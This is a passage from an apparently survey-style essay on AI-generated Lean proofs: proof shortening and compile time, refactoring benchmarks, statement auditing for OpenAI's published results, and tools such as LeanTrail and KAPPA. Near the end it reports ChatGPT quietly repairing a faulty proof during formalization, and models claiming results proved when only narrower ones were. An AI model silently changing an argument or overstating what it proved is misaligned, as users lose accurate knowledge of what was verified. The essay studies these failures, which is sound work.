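b + 1 has to divide both 525 and 147, so it divides their greatest common divisor, 21. So b is 0, 2, 6 or 20. If b is 0 or 2, then c + 1 is 147 or 49, neither of which divides 105. If b is 6, then a, c and d are 74, 20 and 4, and the product of all four numbers is 35,520 instead of 40,320. So b is 20, which gives a = 24, c = 6 and d = 14, and a − d is 10.

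The long proof compiles more than 20 times faster than the short one. A system that minimised length would replace it with the short proof.

Ranking strategies by compile time doesn't fully solve this problem, because the system in *Lean Refactor* still accepts a change only if it makes the proof shorter. It could never turn the short proof into the long one. Its results therefore don't show how fast proofs could compile if they were allowed to get longer.

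### Compile time is mostly not kernel time

Neither Gu and colleagues nor *Lean Refactor* measured kernel time separately. Elaboration usually takes most of the compile time, so their timings can't show whether shortening a proof speeds up rechecking the finished proof term with an independent checker.

Shortening a proof may not speed up both stages equally. When `nlinarith` gets fewer hints, it has less to search through, but it may find the same certificate as before, leaving the kernel just as much to check. Splitting a problem into hundreds of cases probably slows both stages, because the proof term has to cover every case. Gu and colleagues partly blame large proof terms for the slowness of the proof that writes out a sum of 98 terms in full. To settle the question, researchers would need to export the proof terms from before and after shortening and time a kernel on both.

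### Deleting steps and replacing them with automation

Deleting a useless step should rarely make a proof slower to check, but replacing an explicit step with automation can start a new search. Kripner and Straka shorten their prover's proofs by deletion, skipping one tactic at a time and testing whether the later tactics still complete the proof. In one training run, this simplified 59% of the proofs that had more than one tactic.

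*LeanPolish* (Bourigault, 2026) combines deletion with limited replacement, using a conventional program instead of a language model. Where a step completes a goal, the program tries to replace it with a tactic from a fixed list of 15. It also deletes unused facts and merges repeated ones. In most cases, a rule prevents it from replacing a specific step with more general automation. For example, it never replaces the arithmetic tactic `norm_num` with the general simplifier.

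The program removed 19.7% of all tokens from 351 MiniF2F proofs by Goedel-Prover-V2, and 27.5% when Bourigault ran it repeatedly. It removed 6.1% from 19 PutnamBench proofs in one run and 16.1% in repeated runs. It removed much less from the Putnam 2025 solutions of two newer provers, AxiomProver (1.3%) and Seed-Prover 1.5 (2.6%), and almost nothing from mathlib (0.27%). Merging repeated facts made up only 0.8% of the edits and had no clear effect on length, which is consistent with Aryal's finding that lemmas barely affect the size of most proofs.

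Bourigault also trained a language model on the program's edits and used it to look for more. On AxiomProver's proofs, 526 of the 753 edits that used tactics from the program's list broke the rule, usually by replacing an explicit term with automation. Enforcing the rule reduced the total saving from 3.65% to 2.38%. Bourigault measured length and compliance with the rule, so it is unclear how much compile time the rule saves.

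Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-Refactor*, object to using length as the main goal because it can favour compressing the text over creating useful lemmas. Their system extracts parts of a proof, generalises them into separate lemmas, proves those lemmas and rewrites the original proof to use them. They compared it with Claude Code, a coding agent, which worked from a set of refactoring instructions.

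| Proofs | Words removed, Claude Code | Words removed, Proof-Refactor | Quality, Claude Code | Quality, Proof-Refactor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 from PutnamBench | 4.0% | 6.5% | 3.75 | 4.19 |
| 12 from Putnam 2025 | 8.3% | 4.5% | 3.96 | 4.27 |

On the Putnam 2025 proofs, the system with the better quality score removed fewer words. A language model scored the proofs on qualities such as structure, reuse and readability. On 28 problems that people also reviewed, its choice of the better version matched theirs in 75% of cases, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

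### Scoring length, work and compatibility together

A benchmark called Lean Refactor Arena combines several goals in one score. For a proof with t tokens and h heartbeats that compiles in k of the m required Lean versions, the score is the average of

- L = 100(1 − t/t₀),
- H = 100(1 − h/h₀), and
- C = 100k/m,

where t₀ and h₀ are reference values for the original proof.

Suppose the original proof has 200 tokens and uses 10,000 heartbeats. A 40-token proof that uses 9,000 heartbeats has L = 80 and H = 10, while an 80-token proof that uses 2,000 has L = 60 and H = 80. If both compile in every required version, the shorter proof scores 63.3 and the longer one 80. A longer proof can therefore score higher on the benchmark if it reduces heartbeats enough, but the equal weights are a choice, and different weights could reverse the order.

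*Verified Proof Refactoring with Codex and Qwen* (Milikic, Đurić and Kunčak, 2026) describes the entry that won the open-source track. Its instructions tell the model that a longer proof can score higher. The entry averaged 82.18 on 60 problems. Its proofs compiled in every required version, so C was always 100, and L and H must have averaged about 73. An unchanged proof that compiled everywhere would score about 33. The model's search took about 48 hours on four GPUs. A further program that tries fixed simplifications raised the average by just 0.11 points.

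### Do short proofs survive library updates?

Lean and mathlib change often, and an update can break a proof by renaming a lemma or changing how a tactic behaves. *Lean Refactor* took proofs written for Lean 4.19 and tried to compile them in later versions without repairing them. The table shows how many of the 194 MiniF2F proofs and 75 PutnamBench proofs still compiled.

| Benchmark | Lean version | Original proofs | ProofOptimizer | *Lean Refactor* |
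|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniF2F | 4.22 | 187 | 188 | 189 |
| MiniF2F | 4.23 | 151 | 170 | 175 |
| MiniF2F | 4.29 | 140 | 161 | 166 |
| PutnamBench | 4.22 | 64 | 63 | 64 |
| PutnamBench | 4.23 | 61 | 50 | 51 |
| PutnamBench | 4.29 | 52 | 42 | 43 |

With both systems, shortening helped on MiniF2F and hurt on PutnamBench. Much of the difference appeared with one update, from 4.22 to 4.23, which broke 36 of the original MiniF2F proofs but only 14 of those that *Lean Refactor* had shortened. On PutnamBench, it broke three original proofs and 13 shortened ones. The results may therefore depend heavily on which tactics and lemmas that update changed.

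A shorter proof has fewer steps that can break, but each remaining step may depend more on the exact behaviour of a powerful tactic. The number of library results a proof uses doesn't explain the pattern. The system reduced this number in more of the PutnamBench proofs (64%) than the MiniF2F proofs (51%), yet the PutnamBench proofs were the ones that became more fragile. *Lean Refactor* concludes only that the effect depends on the collection of proofs.

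These breakages affect the source text, which Lean has to elaborate again after each update, but they can't affect an already exported proof term. The source needs repair only if someone wants to use the theorem with a newer version of the library.

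## What a person still has to read

A kernel can recheck an exported proof term any number of times, but each check confirms only that the term proves its formal statement. A person still has to decide whether that statement, with the definitions it uses, means what its author claims.

*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows how a definition can change meaning when it is translated into Lean. Suppose a textbook defines n as the smallest natural number for which x + y = n has no solution in natural numbers. It then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. But x = n and y = 0 is a solution for every n, so neither the textbook's n nor its r exists. In Lean, one can define n with the function `sInf`, which returns the smallest element of a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty. This makes n = 0 and r = 1. A single tactic then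 gives a valid proof of the equation, but for a number that the textbook never defined.

### Measuring the audit surface

In August 2026, OpenAI published ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, each with a Lean proof. The Lean project has no unproved steps and uses only the three standard axioms. It keeps the statements in separate files, so that people can read them without the proofs and Comparator can confirm that each proof proves the right statement.

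Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, measured the proofs and statements of ten results. The proofs take up 21,581,745 bytes and the statements 56,901, a ratio of 379 to 1. At 3,000 bytes a page, the statements, which are the audit surface, fill about 19 pages.

Those pages contain 218 local definitions for 38 theorem statements. Many people have used mathlib's definitions, so mistakes in them have had a good chance of being found. A definition written for one project hasn't had that much use, so a reader has to compare it with the standard meaning. The file on spherical codes has 60 local definitions for four theorems. The file on the closest vector problem, which concerns how hard it is to find nearby points in a lattice, has 40, including its own definitions of Turing machines and NP. The files on Ramsey numbers and non-sofic groups have only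 three each.

Kallel and El Louadi conclude that these comparisons, rather than the amount of text, determine how much work an audit takes. They recommend using library definitions wherever they exist, even if this makes the statement files longer.

Whether a formal statement matches the intended one can depend on the order of its quantifiers. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture bounds the density of a sphere packing inside a ball of radius r by π/√18 + c/r. In 2017, N. Scharf pointed out that the constant c in this bound may depend on the packing, while the intended statement needs one c for all packings. In English, "for every packing there is a c" is easy to confuse with "there is a c that works for every packing", and a kernel accepts a proof of either.

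Kallel and El Louadi also argue that no program can settle such questions, even in principle. A formal proof that a statement matches an informal question would need a formal version of the question, and someone would then have to judge whether that version matches the informal one. This argument rules out a proof of the match, but not a program that judges matches as reliably as an expert does.

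### The 223-line Connes statement

One of the ten results is a counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture. Connes conjectured that two groups with property (T) and the infinite conjugacy class (ICC) condition must be isomorphic if their group von Neumann algebras, which are built from the groups, are isomorphic. Property (T) is a kind of rigidity, and the ICC condition requires every element except the identity to have infinitely many conjugates. OpenAI's theorem gives an infinite family of non-isomorphic groups with isomorphic algebras.

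The formal statement has 223 lines and 22 local definitions. Its reader has to be a specialist in von Neumann algebras who is also fluent in Lean. Kallel and El Louadi estimate that such a person could read it in an afternoon but would need days to certify it.

In one of their examples, the reader's time would go into checking the Lean definition of property (T). Roughly, a group has this property if, whenever it acts on a Hilbert space and hardly moves some vectors, it leaves some non-zero vector completely fixed. The Lean definition covers only Hilbert spaces in the same universe as the group, where a universe is a level in Lean's hierarchy of types. Kallel and El Louadi leave open whether this restriction changes the meaning.

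The restriction to spaces in the group's own universe appears to be harmless. If the group acts on a space in a higher universe and hardly moves some vectors, those vectors and their images under the group span a smaller space, which has a copy in the group's own universe. The definition gives a fixed vector in the copy, and therefore one in the original space. Justifying a few words of Lean thus takes a paragraph of functional analysis, and 21 other definitions remain to be checked. This supports the claim that line count is a poor measure of the work.

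The example supports another part of their account less well. Within a day of the release, a critique appeared with the objection that OpenAI's groups do not satisfy the ICC condition. Kallel and El Louadi confirm that the formal statement includes this condition and defines it in the standard way, but they consider the objection especially laborious to resolve, because a reader can't settle it from the statement alone. However, a kernel checks whether the lemmas apply to these groups. If the definition is right and the kernel accepts the proof, the groups satisfy the condition. The objection could then be right only if there were an error in the other definitions, the axioms or the checker.

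In the public dispute, an OpenAI mathematician rebutted the critique, others questioned whether its author's institution existed, and some participants asked language models who was right. After four weeks, Kallel and El Louadi knew of no specialist who had read the statement and publicly said what it means. OpenAI's records list the project as "agent-reviewed", but this doesn't prove that no human read it.

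### What expert reading established

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, examined 18 reports on the ten results, written by reviewers who mostly read the manuscript rather than the Lean files. Every result has at least one report, and none identifies an error in a main result that has held up under scrutiny. The table shows five of the ten results.

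| Result | Reports | Reviewers' findings | Later work by others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-sofic groups | 2 | No error found | Two papers reuse the method to find new examples |
| Connes's conjecture | 1 | Construction judged sound | A separate counterexample, with one pair of groups |
| Quantum parallel repetition | 1 | Objection raised, then withdrawn | None cited |
| Closest vector problem | 2 | No error found, some calculations abbreviated | A stronger theorem |
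| Ehrhart's volume conjecture | 2 | No confirmed error, but checking incomplete | A related result that doesn't verify the proof |

The later work is sometimes stronger evidence than the reports. OpenAI proved that the closest vector problem is hard to approximate within a factor of n^(1/400). A later paper raised the factor to nearly n^(1/8), which implies OpenAI's result if both use the same definitions. The separate counterexample to Connes's conjecture means that the conjecture is false even if OpenAI's proof has a flaw, but it doesn't confirm the infinite family. This counterexample is independent of OpenAI's project, though its author had help from a language model.

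A reviewer objected to the quantum result because the text they were reading, extracted from a PDF, had lost a bar over a symbol. The missing bar turned the probability of failure in the manuscript's formula into the probability of success. The reviewer's reasoning was plausible for the altered formula.

On Ehrhart's conjecture, one reviewer asked for minor revisions and the other for major ones, because several analytic steps in the written argument were too compressed to check. This gives no reason to doubt the Lean proof, which had to fill in every step.

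The 18 reports don't come from 18 independent reviewers, and they vary in depth. Sienicki and Sienicki also contributed to the reports they assess, including the one with the withdrawn objection.

### When the manuscript and the Lean proof differ

A formal proof can leave the accompanying manuscript largely unchecked. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) calls a formalization statement-faithful if it proves the author's claim and argument-faithful if it also follows the author's reasoning. A statement-faithful formalization is enough for a reader who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but relying on the written proof requires one that is also argument-faithful.

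OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, raises both questions. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), about ten thousand agents took 88 hours to prove that a smooth external force can drive a three-dimensional fluid to a singularity in finite time. Formalizing the proof in Lean took another 17 hours. The Clay Mathematics Institute's prize problem has versions with and without an external force, and most people mean the version without one. According to Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, the proof seems eligible for the prize, but only through a controversial loophole.

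A kernel can't determine which version people meant, or whether the Lean statement matches the institute's wording. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) reports that one outsider had rebuilt the project and checked its axioms by 17 September, but that nobody outside OpenAI had announced a check of the wording by 20 September.

Bastounis and colleagues examined the other question, whether the Lean proof follows the 166-page manuscript. In one lemma, N stands for differentiation in a fixed direction v on a two-dimensional torus, and N⁻¹ reverses it. The manuscript and the Lean files bound N⁻¹F in terms of the derivatives of F:

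- manuscript: m derivatives of N⁻¹F need m + 4 derivatives of F
- Lean: m derivatives of N⁻¹F need m + 5 derivatives of F

The Lean bound is weaker because it requires F to have one more bounded derivative. The two proofs differ in how they add up a Fourier series, which writes F as a sum of waves with frequencies k. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, the wave at frequency k has size at most a constant times 1/(1 + |k|)^(m+4). Reversing N multiplies this by at most a constant times 1 + |k|, and taking m derivatives multiplies it by at most a constant times |k|ᵐ. The result is at most a constant times 1/(1 + |k|)³, which has a finite sum over a two-dimensional grid of frequencies. The Lean proof uses a general lemma that sums fourth powers, so it needs the extra derivative.

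The manuscript's stronger bound therefore looks correct, but the Lean files don't prove it. The final theorem doesn't need it, since the Lean proof of that theorem uses the weaker bound. The manuscript and the Lean files differ more in a proof that two solutions must agree, where they bound the same integral by different methods and get bounds that are hard to compare.

Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct. They show that Lean's acceptance is not evidence for these parts of the manuscript, but they do not claim that the manuscript is wrong. OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply or a correction.

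Such mismatches arise because an AI system that must produce a valid Lean proof can change the argument until the kernel accepts it. In a small test, Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked it to write this argument in Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factors and returned a valid proof, which could have misled a user into thinking the original was sound.

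They also prove that no algorithm can always tell whether a text has a faithful translation. Their proof uses definitions like the textbook's n, but with polynomial equations so complicated that even a program able to solve the halting problem couldn't always tell whether n exists. Like Statman's theorem about conversion, this is a worst-case result and doesn't show how often translations fail in ordinary papers.

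### Tools that reduce the reading

A repository can compile without containing the main result of the paper it accompanies. *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026) comes with a Lean library about the Navier–Stokes equations that, by its own account, contains no Navier–Stokes object. Its theorems concern sequences and functions of real numbers, and the equations enter only through assumptions. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) mentions a result in probability whose Lean proof covers only a special case.

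*What Has Actually Been Proved?* (Venturim, Silva and colleagues, 2026) introduces LeanTrail, a tool that looks for such gaps by going through a paper item by item. For each definition or theorem, a conventional search picks at least 20 candidates from the Lean project. A language model then decides whether any of them states the same result or a partial version of it. A separate program follows each declaration's dependencies to find unfinished proofs. The model can misjudge a statement, but it isn't given this program's results, so it can't make an unfinished proof count as complete.

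Two people labelled 98 items from three projects, and LeanTrail assigned the right status to 91.8% of them with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 92.5% with GPT-6 Sol. When LeanTrail reported an item as fully formalized, it was wrong 17.9% of the time with Gemini and never with GPT-6 Sol. But it recognised only 52.4% of the fully formalized items with GPT-6 Sol, compared with 85.7% with Gemini, because GPT-6 Sol flagged harmless differences such as a rounded threshold.

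These percentages come from few cases. Only seven of the 98 items were fully formalized. Another 50 were missing from the Lean projects altogether, and a missing item is easier to detect than a subtle change of meaning. Venturim and colleagues advise having a person confirm every item that LeanTrail reports as formalized. GPT-6 Sol's errors are better for an auditor who wants to avoid false assurance, because they require extra reading but don't hide a mismatch.

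In an earlier project, AI systems did most of the semantic checking. Meta announced in spring 2026 that it had translated 26 textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. According to Bastounis and colleagues, one member of the Lean community examined a book in which 56% of the target statements were supposedly formalized and couldn't find a formalized statement without a fatal error. Agreement between models also calls for caution because, as Eigner and colleagues point out, two systems that misread a claim in the same way will agree.

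### Proofs that exist only in prose

Many AI-written proofs have no Lean version. In October 2026, OpenAI released 719 mathematics manuscripts in 372 families. Eigner and colleagues report that about 42% of the main results have Lean formalizations, which leaves about 58% with only a written argument. OpenAI warns that some of these "could have issues".

For such proofs, a person has to read the whole text. *KAPPA* (She and Wang, 2026) describes a set of AI agents that reduces this reading by translating a paper's own proofs into Lean. One agent writes the formal statement, and a second compares it with the paper before the prover starts. The prover has to follow the paper's steps and may not substitute another argument if a step fails. Another agent then investigates whether the error is in the paper. Results that the paper cites without proof become explicit assumptions for a person to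 check.

She and Wang tried KAPPA on the original versions of three published statistics papers that had since been corrected, and it found the known error in each. One paper called a corollary "a direct consequence" of a theorem, but KAPPA proved that one of the theorem's conditions fails when a parameter β lies between 2 and log₂ 6 (about 2.58). A correction published seven years after the original paper gives the same range.

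The same language model, working with Lean but without KAPPA's procedure, classified fewer results correctly on the longest of the three papers. It also reported some statements as proved when it had proved only narrower ones. This suggests that a model's judgement gets less reliable as papers get longer, but one comparison can't separate the effect of length from that of subject matter or show how fast accuracy falls. The reports on OpenAI's ten results suggest that compression can hinder human reviewers as much as length does, since the reviewer of Ehrhart's conjecture asked for more detail.

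Measured figures for expert time are scarce. She and Wang say that formalizing one statistics paper by hand can take weeks. The afternoon and the days that Kallel and El Louadi give for the Connes statement are estimates. If each main statement took two days to judge, OpenAI's 372 families would take specialists in many fields about three working years in total. Kallel and El Louadi want laboratories to publish how many hours people spend on formalization and statement review, who does the review and how many problems the model attempts. Institutions could then work out how many reviewers they need.

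### Does it matter that nobody reads the proof?

Mathematicians can accept a result without reading its formal proof. Quanta Magazine reports that the Lean check of the Navier–Stokes result gave mathematicians confidence that it is correct, although outside review was still incomplete. For establishing only that a theorem is true, a proof of 13 million lines is as good as a proof of 13 lines, provided that the checker can finish and someone has read the statement.

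Kallel and El Louadi point out that having a kernel check a proof line by line removes an incidental check on the statement. A person who does that work has to understand the objects in the proof, and so notices if the statement is strange. They contrast the Connes dispute with OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture in May 2026. On the day OpenAI announced the disproof, five mathematicians published a shortened version that they had verified themselves, and other mathematicians accepted the result within weeks. The two cases also differ in subject and difficulty, so they don't prove that the human version explains the different outcomes.

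People also want more from a proof than confirmation that the theorem is true. Bastounis and colleagues argue that a correct but incomprehensible Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be worth less than a readable one, because mathematicians hope to apply the proof's ideas elsewhere. The results in the two papers that found new non-sofic groups depended on understanding OpenAI's method, not just knowing that it worked. Longer proofs also make a library harder to maintain, because someone has to find and repair whatever an update breaks. The redundant steps in AI-written proofs add to that work.

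A manuscript can explain the ideas readably, but if the Lean proof uses a different argument, the kernel hasn't checked the one people read. Requiring the formal proof to follow the manuscript, as KAPPA does, would give readers an argument that is both readable and checked. But the prover could no longer switch to an easier argument, and some correct theorems would be left without a finished formal proof because one step of the written proof is wrong or too hard to formalize.
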